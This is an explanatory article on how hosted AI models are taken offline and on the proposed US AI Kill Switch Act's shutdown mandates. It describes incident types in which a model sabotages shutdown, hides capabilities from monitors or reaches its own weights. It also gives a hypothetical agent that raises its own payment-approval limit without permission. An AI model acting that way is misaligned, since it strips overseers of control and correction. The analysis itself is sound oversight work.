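# Shutting down hosted AI models: existing cloud teardown and legal kill-switch mandates

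## Hosted AI models and what it means to shut one down

A hosted AI model runs on machines owned by its developer or a cloud company, and customers use it over a network. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are hosted. Neither people who type questions into these services nor companies whose software sends them documents receive a copy of the model.

Whoever runs the machines can cut that connection, and in 2026 this became a political issue. In June, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdrew two of its models from all customers after an order from the US government, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to stop them. People who debate such measures often mean quite different acts by "shutting down" a model.

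### Who runs what

Several companies may be involved in providing a model to the people who use it. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. A cloud company owns data centres, which are buildings full of computers, and rents out time on those computers. The customer pays for the model's answers and often builds a product on top of them, so the people who use the product may not know whose model is answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern models in use, treats developer, deployer and user as separate roles because the company that trained a model is often not the one that serves it.

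Besides renting out machines, some cloud companies act as reselling clouds, which offer another developer's model to their own customers from their own machines. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's engineering account of faults from the summer of 2025. A Bedrock customer has an account with Amazon and may have none with Anthropic.

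Customers can also have some control over how a hosted model runs. AWS's *Deploy a model*, a page of instructions from Amazon's cloud division, describes how a customer subscribes to a model and chooses the type and number of machines that will answer its requests, while Amazon does the hosting. The developer, the cloud company reselling the model and the customer may therefore each be able to stop some of its running copies, and an outsider cannot easily tell which of the three, if any, could stop every copy.

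### One request, there and back

Suppose an insurer uses a program that sends each incoming claim letter to a hosted model to get a short summary. The program puts the letter and the instruction into a message, along with the model's name and a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. It then sends the message to an endpoint, the network address where the service accepts requests. The message follows the service's application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program's requests to another.

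Software at the other end checks the key, confirms that the account may use this model and is within its limits, and then picks one of the model's running copies to handle the request. A popular model runs as many copies at once, possibly on different kinds of machines. InfoQ (2025), a trade publication that covered the Claude faults, described a service running on three hardware platforms and listed the routing logic among the places where bugs had appeared.

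A hosted copy of an AI model has two parts, the weights and the inference software. The weights are a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between a model's nodes. During training, the developer runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights do nothing on their own. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, calls them "just numbers" and explains that the inference software has to carry out the operations they encode.

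Inference is running the two together on an input to get an output. The model takes in the claim letter and produces the summary a fragment of a word at a time. The service sends the summary back along the same connection, and the insurer's program files it with the claim. This takes seconds, and inference ordinarily reads the weights without changing them. Training does change them, and a developer will often train its next model on one group of machines while another group serves the current one.

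Now suppose the insurer gives its program tools, such as the claims database, an email account and the payment system, and lets the model choose a tool, look at the result and choose again. The program and the model together make up an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

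Using a model as an agent, unlike sending it a plain request, splits control between the model's provider and whoever runs the program that acts on the model's output. Perez, a law professor, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request to send it. A program with access to the email account, which engineers often call the harness, then sends the email. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a newspaper article, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the harness to a stage and the model to an actor with an understudy, because the harness can switch to another company's model if the first becomes unavailable. In the insurer's case, the harness runs on the insurer's computers, so the model's provider can stop responding to the harness but cannot switch it off.

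### Hosted, downloadable and installed models

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The developer of a hosted model shares the weights only with any clouds that serve the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the same distinction between closed models, which match the "hosted access" category of an earlier classification, and models with downloadable weights.

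The important difference for shutdown is that a developer cannot close an open-weight model after releasing it, though it can open a proprietary model later, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The developer can stop offering the download, but the copies people already have will keep working.

These categories overlap because cloud companies also host open-weight models. For example, a guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's technical help site, lists Meta's open-weight Llama 3 among the models on Bedrock. Amazon can cut off an insurer that uses Llama 3 on Bedrock, but the insurer can then download the same weights and run them on its own machines, if they are powerful enough. "Hosted" describes where a particular copy runs, and it applies to the whole model only when nobody else holds the weights.

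A model can also run on a customer's own machines from the start, whether its weights are open or privately licensed from the developer. *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Mondaq's legal guidance for businesses, explains that these copies are harder to shut down because whoever gives the command needs remote access to the machine, and the customer must not have tampered with it to block the command.

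Some customers deliberately limit outside access to their systems. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so it cannot receive remote commands. A sovereign cloud is less drastic. The customer still uses cloud hosting, but the provider sets it up to prevent foreign companies and governments from reading or disabling what runs there. A given sovereign cloud may not achieve this as well as its seller promises.

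### Five meanings of "shut down"

The term "kill switch" is used loosely. Mondaq defines it as any technical means of preventing access to a technology, which would include cancelling a single password. "Shutdown" can refer to at least five different acts, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A developer called Harbour sells access to a hosted model, Tern, through its own API and through one cloud provider that resells it. Harbour is also training a successor, Tern 2, on a separate group of machines. Tern 2 started from a copy of Tern's weights and has since diverged from them.

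Barring a user is the smallest of the five. Harbour discovers that one customer has been using Tern to write scam emails and cancels that customer's key. Other customers' requests still go through, Tern stays on sale, Tern 2's training continues and the weights stay where they were. A customer's administrators can also block access within their own organisation. The AWS re:Post guide explains how to remove access to most Bedrock models and, for the few that don't support removal, suggests an access policy that blocks inference calls.

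Withdrawing a model from sale may not affect the customers who already use it. Suppose Harbour takes Tern off its price list, so new customers can no longer sign up. Harbour still serves its existing customers, whose contracts run until the end of the year, so it has barred nobody and stopped no running copy. Real systems also separate permission to buy from permission to use. According to AWS's documentation on model access, a user who has subscribed to a model in one region can request access to it in every region that offers it, even where the user lacks permission to subscribe.

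Most people probably take "shut down" to mean stopping all inference. On a Friday night, Harbour finds a dangerous fault in Tern. It stops every running copy on its own machines and gets the reselling cloud to do the same, so nobody can use Tern. Accounts stay open, Tern stays on the price list with a notice about the interruption, and the successor's training continues. The weights are still in storage, and on Monday, with the fault repaired, Harbour loads them and starts Tern again.

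"All" includes the copies of Tern that Harbour's own staff and automated tests use. If Harbour had disconnected only its paying customers, those copies would have kept running with the fault still in them.

Stopping training does not interrupt service to customers. If Harbour halts the run that is producing Tern 2, Tern continues to answer claim letters. Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, so Harbour need not lose much work and can resume later from the last saved version.

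Training and inference are harder to separate within a training run. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, improves a model by rewarding it for desirable outputs, as Bengio and colleagues define it. The model has to produce those outputs before they can be rewarded, so Tern 2 does inference throughout the run, even though none of it is for customers. An instruction to stop all inference by Tern 2, read literally, would therefore end its training too, whereas an instruction to stop serving it to the public would not.

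Deleting the weights is the most final act, but it can be the slowest to take effect. If Harbour erases the file of Tern's weights from its storage, the running copies may well keep answering, because each has already loaded the weights into its own machine's memory. When one of those machines restarts, it can't reload the model because the file is gone. Tern 2 is unaffected because it has its own file.

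Deletion is therefore independent of the other acts only until every copy is gone, when inference has to end too. Deleting every copy is hard, because that includes the backups, whatever the reselling cloud holds and any copy that a thief has taken. If Harbour does delete them all, it cannot reverse the decision. It could train a new model by the same recipe, at great expense, but would in all likelihood get different numbers.

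Operators can restrict a model without shutting it down by slowing it, disabling one of its capabilities or suspending some of its users. The AI Kill Switch Act covers some of these measures. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Ted Lieu's office, describes a capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" a system.

None of the five acts reverses what an agent has already done. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article in Gulf News, gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. If the insurer's agent runs on Tern, Harbour's Friday-night stop takes away its model, but the harness may switch to a competitor's model and continue. To halt the harness, somebody has to revoke its credentials, close its accounts or cut its connection. Perez regards these as conventional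 measures that work whatever the model produces. The customer and the services that the agent uses, rather than Harbour, control most of them.

### The dispute

Cloud companies and their customers stop services every day through a procedure called teardown: they cut access to the service, stop its running copies, and release the machines for other work. A kill-switch mandate is a law that imposes a capability duty, which requires the operator to keep the means of stopping a model, or lets an authority issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to restrict or stop a particular model. Some mandates do both. People disagree about how much such a law would change. Some argue that it adds little because an operator can already tear down a hosted model whenever it likes. Supporters answer that it adds a standing duty to keep the switch working, proof that it works, and an outside authority that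 can order its use. Others are concerned with infrastructure other than hosted models, and argue that some of it is out of reach of operators and lawmakers alike because its builders meant it to be impossible for outsiders, or for anyone, to take down.

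## How a cloud-hosted model is taken offline

Developers regularly take hosted models offline, usually to free machines for newer models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public record of which Claude models are in service, lists eight with retirement dates in 2026, from Claude Opus 3 in January to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, emails customers who still use it through Anthropic's own API, and recommends a replacement. After the retirement date, requests for the old model return a 404 error, the standard web response for something that can't be found.

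Cloud companies that resell models have similar routines. AWS gives six months' notice for most models on Bedrock and 45 days for the others, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, emails customers 14 days before a retirement and removes the model from its control panel a week later. Requests from customers' programs keep working for another week and then get the same 404 error.

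Operators can switch hosted models off, and they often do so when they retire them. Retirement is weaker evidence that they could do it in an emergency, because customers have weeks to move and nobody is in a hurry. It also does not guarantee that every copy has stopped. Anthropic defines a retired model as one that is unavailable and whose requests fail, but a developer could meet that definition while its staff kept a few copies running.

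### Listing what has to stop

Harbour, the invented developer from earlier, finds a dangerous fault in its model Tern. Before its engineers change anything, they need to know what counts as Tern.

One model can have several names. Anthropic sold Claude Sonnet 4.5 under a name that included its release date and under a shorter, undated one, and the model's retirement notice covers both. If an operator blocks only one name, customers who use the other can still use the model.

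Fine-tuned variants are easier to miss. A customer makes one by training a copy of the model further on its own examples, such as an insurer's past claims. The variant probably shares the original's faults, but it has its own name and running copies. When AWS puts a model into "Legacy" status, its term for the notice period before retirement, customers can't start new fine-tuning on it, but they can still use their existing variants and set up new deployments of them. That is sensible for a planned retirement, but in an emergency Harbour would need every variant on its list.

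The list also has to cover regions, the geographic areas in which cloud companies group their data centres. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, allows a model to be in the process of being retired in one region while it is fully active in another. Both this policy and the new one also let a customer keep using a model after its end date under a private arrangement with the developer. Harbour's sales staff may know about such arrangements even if its engineers don't.

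### Refusing new requests and revoking access

The gateway is the software that checks each incoming request and passes it to a running copy of a model. Harbour's engineers can now set it to reject any request that names Tern or one of its variants. Customers keep their accounts and can still use Harbour's other models.

The engineers have to do this in every region. Google Cloud offers Claude through a "global" endpoint that sends each request to any region with spare capacity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. If an operator closed one region behind such an endpoint, the requests would go to the others. Anthropic also advises customers who buy Claude through more than one platform that they can switch when one fails.

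Operators can also revoke keys and accounts, but this affects more than the model being shut down, because a customer's key usually works for more than one model. An ordinary retirement doesn't require it. Revocation makes sense when the operator suspects that someone can reach the model without going through the gateway, and for the accounts that staff and automated tests use. The engineers doing the teardown need their credentials until the end, so revoking everything at once could lock them out.

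Permission changes also take time to spread. A change to an access policy on Google's cloud typically takes two minutes and can take seven or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Changing who belongs to a group typically takes several minutes and can take hours, and removing someone is generally slower than adding them. AWS has a similar delay because it records permission changes for all its commercial regions at one site in Northern Virginia, then copies them to a separate system in each region that does the checking. According to AWS's security blog, an administrator who looks up a new rule right after writing it will see it, but the regional systems may still be applying the old one.

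Waiting for keys to expire is even slower, because a short-term key can last up to 12 hours on one of the platforms that sell Claude.

### Ending work in progress

Closing the gateway does not stop work that the service has already accepted. The operator can cancel that work or let it finish, which engineers call draining. The choice hardly matters for a single claim letter, because summarizing it takes seconds.

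How a model is taken offline matters a great deal for batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. A batch at Anthropic can contain 100,000 requests. Most batches finish within an hour, but a slow one can run for 24 hours before it expires.

Cancelling a batch takes time too. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, a job can remain in a "cancelling" state for up to ten minutes, after which the customer receives any results that were ready. Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch* says that the system may first complete requests it can't interrupt, so a cancellation may not stop any requests. Both documents describe how customers cancel their own jobs. An operator can act more abruptly because it can also stop the copies of the model that process those jobs.

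Agent sessions can last longer than batches. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes sessions that run for up to six hours without user input before someone has to confirm that they should continue. Agent sessions on Anthropic's own service have no such limit. An operator that closed its gateway and waited for the agents to finish could wait indefinitely, so it has to end their sessions itself.

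### Stopping the copies for good

A popular model runs as many copies, some of which will crash or sit on machines that need repair. Operators use orchestration software, such as the widely used open-source program Kubernetes, to start copies, monitor them and replace the ones that stop. A developer may use something else for its largest models, but any software that keeps a service running through crashes has to do much the same thing.

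The operator gives Kubernetes a target, say 40 copies of Tern. A component called a ReplicaSet compares the target with the number of copies running and starts or deletes copies until the two match. According to the Kubernetes manual page *ReplicaSet*, the component replaces copies that stop for any reason.

If an engineer kills all 40 copies of Tern but leaves the target at 40, Kubernetes will start 40 more because it can't distinguish a deliberate kill from a crash. Kubernetes is working normally, and Tern isn't resisting shutdown. If the engineer sets the target to zero instead, Kubernetes deletes the copies and doesn't replace them.

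A ReplicaSet usually belongs to a Deployment, a higher-level component with its own target number of copies. The engineer needs to change the target there, because the Deployment can otherwise restore the old one. Many services also have an autoscaler, which raises and lowers the target as demand changes, and the engineer should switch that off too. The autoscaler in the manual's example keeps between three and ten copies running.

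Some copies can keep running even after the target number is set to zero. Kubernetes identifies the copies it manages by their labels, and engineers sometimes change a label to set a misbehaving copy aside for study. Kubernetes then starts a replacement and stops counting the relabeled copy, which keeps running. An engineer can also delete a ReplicaSet, the Kubernetes object that maintains the number of copies, with an option that leaves all its copies running unmanaged.

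When Kubernetes deletes a copy, it sends a shutdown signal and then waits for a grace period before killing it. The default is 30 seconds, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*, but operators can set a longer one. Kubernetes' tutorial *Explore Termination Behavior for Pods And Their Endpoints* uses 120 seconds, and its example server continues to process requests throughout that period.

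The rest of the order is more flexible. Harbour closes the gateway before cancelling jobs so that customers can't submit new ones, and it cancels the jobs before stopping the copies so that customers get clean results. In an emergency, it could skip both steps and set the target to zero immediately. Tern would stop sooner, but customers would get errors and lose unfinished work.

### Machines, weights and checks

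Once the copies have stopped, Harbour can release the machines by returning them to the cloud company that rents them out or giving them to another model. Tern is already stopped at this point, but releasing the machines makes an accidental restart less likely. Until then, Harbour could bring Tern back in the time it takes to load the weights, whereas after the release it would have to find free machines first.

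Anthropic doesn't normally destroy a model's weights when it retires the model. It has committed to preserving them for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. In an emergency, an operator can seal the weights by removing the serving system's permission to read the file, so that no new copy of the model can load it. Sealing seems a better first choice than deletion because it is reversible and keeps the faulty model available to the people investigating what went wrong. Deletion also has to cover the backups, and it may have to wait because some storage systems have deletion locks that prevent even the owner from erasing a file before a set date.

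Finally, the engineers check that the model no longer responds. They send test requests under every name on their list to every endpoint in every region. An error shows that the gateway is closed, but copies may still be running behind it. A normal answer may come from a different model if requests are being redirected. For example, Databricks, a data company that resells other developers' models, planned to redirect requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash starting November 19, 2026. The engineers therefore also need a count of running copies from inside the system, including copies that have received the signal to stop but haven't finished. Recent versions of Kubernetes can report the copies that are still stopping separately.

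### Who can reach a model in a reselling cloud

Harbour can follow this procedure on machines it runs. Whether it can do the same inside a reselling cloud depends on how the cloud has set up its service, which Amazon documents clearly for Bedrock.

Amazon keeps a Model Deployment Account for each developer whose models it sells, in each region where Bedrock operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and developers cannot access them. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies all of the developer's inference and training software into these accounts and serves customers from there.

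Amazon keeps model developers out of Bedrock and presents this as a privacy measure, because developers can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS alone to handle their data. This arrangement also means that Anthropic can't log in to Bedrock to stop Claude and has to get AWS to do it.

A developer may have a contractual right to require a cloud provider to remove its model. Bedrock's terms for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follow OpenAI's retirement schedule, including its exceptions for safety or compliance. OpenAI therefore seems to have some control over when the model is removed from Bedrock, although AWS's staff would have to remove it.

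A cloud company can also sell a version of the same model that the developer runs. With Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon checks customers' identities and bills them, while Anthropic runs the model. Amazon could cut customers off by refusing their logins, or Anthropic could do so by closing its gateway. Google Cloud also sells both a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude.

| How customers reach Claude | Who runs the copies | Who checks logins | Who sets the retirement date |
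|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google |

When a developer retires a model, the copies that resellers run don't automatically shut down. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own API on June 15, 2026, but Databricks scheduled its own retirement of the model for October 9, almost four months later. These were planned schedules for an ageing model, so they don't suggest that a reseller would refuse an urgent request.

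### A worked example

In this invented example, a company called Harbour decides at 22:00 on Friday to take its model, Tern, offline. Harbour sells Tern through three channels. The first is its own API, which runs in two regions. The second is a cloud marketplace, also in two regions, where the cloud company handles logins and billing but Harbour runs the copies of the model. The third is a reselling cloud that runs its own copies in three more regions, and Harbour has no access to them.

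At 22:00, Harbour sends the blocking setting to its own API and the marketplace service, and phones the reselling cloud. The cloud's staff send their own blocking setting at 22:25, after confirming that the call is genuine and finding the right engineer.

The setting reaches the two regions behind Harbour's API in two and seven minutes, the two marketplace regions in two and five, and the reselling cloud's three regions in two, four and seven. In each channel, the engineers wait for the slowest region to close, then cancel the running jobs. Batch jobs on Harbour's API and at the reselling cloud take ten minutes to cancel. The marketplace has only agent sessions, which end within three minutes. The engineers then set the target number of copies to zero, and the copies have a two-minute grace period.

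| | Harbour's API | Marketplace | Reselling cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking setting sent | 22:00 | 22:00 | 22:25 |
| New requests fail in every region | 22:07 | 22:05 | 22:32 |
| Last running job ends | 22:17 | 22:08 | 22:42 |
| Last copy stops | 22:19 | 22:10 | 22:44 |

New requests fail everywhere from 22:32, the last job ends at 22:42 and the last copy stops at 22:44. The three channels shut down in parallel, so the total time depends on the slowest, the reselling cloud. It takes 44 minutes: 25 to hand over the shutdown request, 7 for the setting to spread, 10 to cancel jobs and 2 for the grace period.

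If the engineers let batch jobs finish instead of cancelling them, the shutdown time could increase from 44 minutes to more than a day. If a batch can run for 24 hours, the reselling cloud could accept one just before 22:32 on Friday and still be working on it just before 22:32 on Saturday, so the last copy might not stop until 22:34 that evening.

Suppose instead that everyone skips the orderly steps and sets the target to zero as soon as they can. Harbour's own copies stop at 22:02 and the reselling cloud's at 22:27. Customers lose their unfinished jobs, and Tern stops 17 minutes earlier than under the orderly plan. The phone call takes up 25 of the remaining 27 minutes. With these numbers, Harbour would gain more from agreeing on an emergency contact with its reseller in advance than from any improvement to its software.

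Some of the durations are based on real documentation. Seven minutes is the slower figure Google gives for a policy change, ten minutes is OpenAI's limit for cancelling a batch, and two minutes is the grace period in the Kubernetes tutorial. The 25-minute phone call, the largest number in the sum, has no such basis. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is a better guide to how long the human part takes.

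### What teardown leaves behind

By 22:44 nobody can get a new answer from Tern, but customers still have the answers they saved. The insurer still has its summaries, including any that the fault made wrong. Some answers may reach customers after the shutdown. Anthropic keeps batch results available for download for 29 days after a customer creates the batch, and OpenAI keeps the partial results of a cancelled batch. If Harbour has a similar policy and doesn't want customers to use Tern's last outputs, it has to block the downloads too.

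Programs that an agent has started elsewhere also keep running. Say the insurer's agent wrote a short script on Friday afternoon and scheduled it to email customers every night from one of the insurer's computers. The script is ordinary code that runs without Tern, so the emails still go out on Friday night. Harbour may not know that the script exists. Anthropic's agent service, for example, lets customers run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace, on their own machines. Only the insurer, or whoever runs its email service, can stop the script.

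Copied weights are the most serious leftover, because they can be used to run the model again. If someone stole Tern's weights before Friday, none of Harbour's measures affects the stolen copy, which doesn't need Harbour's keys, accounts or gateway. The same is true of a copy that Harbour has licensed to a customer for an air-gapped system. Harbour can stop that copy only with the help of someone on site.

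## What the AI Kill Switch Act would require, compared with ordinary teardown

In the invented example, Harbour's managers chose to take Tern offline. No law required Harbour to have a working shutdown procedure, and no official could order it to use one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would create both the requirement and the power to give such orders, but only for the largest AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the official version may differ slightly.

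The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and give most of the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that deals with computer security. CISA would have 90 days after enactment to write a rule requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, and that duty would begin only once the rule existed. A separate clause, which doesn't depend on the rule, would let the department order a shutdown.

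### Which companies and models it covers

The bill applies only to models developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at U.S. market prices for cloud computing. DHS calculates the cost, and the same rule applies whether a developer owns or rents its chips.

Because the test uses a price, the models it covers would change as computing gets cheaper. Suppose Harbour used 40 million chip-hours to develop Tern. At $3 an hour, the computing costs $120 million, and the bill covers Tern. At $2 an hour, it costs $80 million, and the bill wouldn't cover a new model developed with the same amount of computing. Tern itself might no longer be covered either, since the bill doesn't set the date at which computing is priced. CISA would be required to update the definitions of covered companies and covered models every year, and could correct for this then.

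The company has to meet three conditions. It must operate the model or a system that incorporates it. It must make the model available to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

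The revenue condition is ambiguous because "the technology" could mean one model or all of a company's large models. Suppose Harbour releases Tern 2, its newest and probably most capable model, in March 2027. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill wouldn't cover Tern 2 until January 2028 at the earliest, because Tern 2 earned nothing in 2026. If the test applies to all of Harbour's large models together, the bill would cover Tern 2 from the start because of Tern's revenue. The second reading fits the bill's purpose much better, but the wording allows both.

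Models that a developer hasn't released raise a similar problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. On that reading, Harbour would have no duty for Tern 2 while only its own staff used it. But the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", so one could argue that Harbour, which is already covered because of Tern, must also be able to stop Tern 2.

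Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but the text has no exception for a company that earns $500 million from hosting such a model.

### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

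- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered model, or interference with one;
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

In a loss-of-control scenario, the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. In the bill's four examples, the model disobeys instructions where critical infrastructure or other high stakes are involved, changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gets unauthorized access to its own weights.

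Lieu says the legislation is needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but only the second kind of incident requires any harm. Suppose the insurer's agent, which needs a human's approval to pay out more than $10,000, edits its own settings to raise that limit to $20,000 so that it can clear the queue faster. Nobody loses money, and an employee later changes the setting back. The agent has still altered an operating rule without permission, so this looks like a loss-of-control scenario if clearing the queue in this way counts as an unintended goal and the insurer counts as an "operator", a word the bill doesn't define.

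DHS would be unlikely to shut Tern down over a payment limit, because the bill requires its orders to be proportionate. But under the CISA rule, Harbour would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. If agents often cause such incidents, there could be many reports.

The definition is narrow in one respect, because the incident must already have happened. Anadolu Agency's explainer, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, describes a power to act against systems that escape human control or "pose a risk of catastrophic harm". But if Harbour's engineers found Tern's fault in a review, before Tern had done anything wrong, DHS would have no grounds for an order and would have to rely on Harbour to act. The low bar for the other kinds of incident reduces this limitation, since a model that is about to do something terrible may well have already hidden something from its monitors,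 which would itself count as an incident.

None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. The exclusion makes sense for a test that stays contained. A developer that issues a fake shutdown command to see whether its model will sabotage the shutdown shouldn't have to report the result as an emergency.

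The bill is less clear about tests that escape their controlled environment. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question whether the bill would reach an incident like the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began inside an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. One could argue that testing ended when the model left the controlled environment. But because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", a company's lawyers could answer that everything the model did was part of the test. CISA's yearly updates wouldn't help much, because they can change only the definitions of covered companies and covered models, not the definition of an incident.

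### The bill's clauses and the steps of a teardown

| What the bill provides | Closest step in an ordinary teardown |
|---|---|
| Be able to stop inference | Set the target number of copies to zero |
| Be able to end users' access | Close the gateway in every region |
| Be able to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Revoke keys or accounts |
| Be able to shut the model down | The whole procedure |
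| Maintain these abilities as a standing duty | None |
| Report an incident within 15 days of learning of it | None |
| Carry out a government order | None |
| Notify users and operators affected by an order | Emails to customers before a retirement |
| Preserve weights and telemetry after an order | None; the operator may keep or delete them |
| Confirm compliance and undergo a government audit | None; the engineers check their own work |
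| Pay up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | None |

A competent operator already has most of what the first four rows require. Suspending a "pattern of use" takes a little more than revoking a key, because the operator also needs monitoring that can recognise the same behaviour across several accounts. Harbour must be able to suspend accounts that DHS identifies as well as those it finds itself.

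The bill lists "stop inference" and "shut down" as separate abilities but defines neither. Shutting down presumably means more than stopping inference. It can't mean deleting the weights, at least after an order, because the company must then preserve them. The list doesn't mention stopping training. But an order "may include" the listed actions, so DHS could probably argue that it may demand others, such as halting the training of Tern 2, if they are proportionate to the incident.

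The standing duty would affect Harbour long before any emergency. Harbour can now sell Tern through a new channel and work out later how to close it. Under the bill, it would need to have a way to close that channel the whole time it sold Tern there. Engineers who moved the service to new machines or replaced the gateway would have to make sure the shutdown procedure still worked.

If DHS issued an order, Harbour's staff would carry it out. Anadolu Agency points out that the bill would not give the department direct access to developers' servers or create a universal government switch. Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask DHS to reconsider and go to court, but a request to reconsider would not suspend the order.

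Preservation would change the teardown itself. Telemetry is the records a running system produces about its own activity, such as which requests arrived and which tools an agent used. Some of these records may exist only on the machines that run the model, and they may disappear if Harbour stops the copies and returns the machines to the cloud company. Harbour's engineers would have to save them before releasing the machines. Harbour could also no longer use deletion as an emergency measure.

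After Harbour confirmed that it had complied, DHS would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. An outside check could catch things that Harbour's engineers had missed or chosen not to count, such as internal copies still serving staff. The public might learn little about the check, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from federal, state and local disclosure laws. DHS would, however, have to report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions DHS had ordered.

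The fines are maximums, and DHS could impose them only after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company with $500 million a year in revenue from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than even the lower maximum. The $20 million fine equals the daily revenue of a model that brings in $7.3 billion a year, so a company with more revenue than that might decide that paying was cheaper than complying. DHS can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief". That would presumably include a court order to stop the model, even if the company was willing to pay the fines.

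The bill also makes an exception for a technical defect that causes a violation, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a reporting form sent to the wrong address, but the exception applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If DHS ordered Harbour to stop Tern and the switch failed because of a software fault, Harbour could argue that it owed nothing as long as it repaired the fault within 30 days of discovering it.

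### Deadlines, drills and standards

The bill sets no time limit in hours for stopping a model, although Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* describes a duty to be able to shut models down "at short notice". The bill uses the phrase "as soon as practicable" only for the steps that follow an order, which are preserving the weights, notifying users and confirming that the company has complied. DHS could set a deadline in the order itself, and would probably need to.

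Harbour's Friday night shows how much the phrase leaves open. The orderly shutdown took 44 minutes. If Harbour had let its reseller's batch jobs finish, the last copy might have run for another day. Harbour could have told DHS that cancelling work customers had paid for was unfair to them, and so not practicable. A one-hour deadline would have ruled out waiting for the jobs to finish.

The bill doesn't require drills either. A company could maintain its capability on paper for years without using it, and the mandatory audit comes only after an order. CISA might be able to require testing in its rule by arguing that a company can't "maintain" a capability without checking it. It could also use its powers to investigate and demand documents, but both steps are at its discretion. Combined with the 30-day escape clause, the lack of required drills gives companies an incentive not to test, since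 a company that never tests its switch never discovers the defect and the 30 days never start.

In an August interview, Lieu compared the bill to crash testing for cars. He said it would not slow companies' development of models, and would only ensure that somebody could shut down a finished model found to have a catastrophic flaw. The comparison overstates what the bill requires. Carmakers crash-test cars to learn how they perform before people get hurt, whereas H.R. 9917 requires no test of the model or the switch. The bill is closer to a rule that every car must have brakes, with an inspection after the first serious accident.

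CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down models. But its rule is due at 90 days, so companies might have to build the shutdown capability three months before seeing the government's advice on how to build it.

The bill would require CISA only to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, reducing its computing power or disabling individual capabilities, when it writes its rule. CISA could leave them out. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, however, presents slowing a model down as something developers would have to be able to do, and Anadolu Agency likewise includes reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities.

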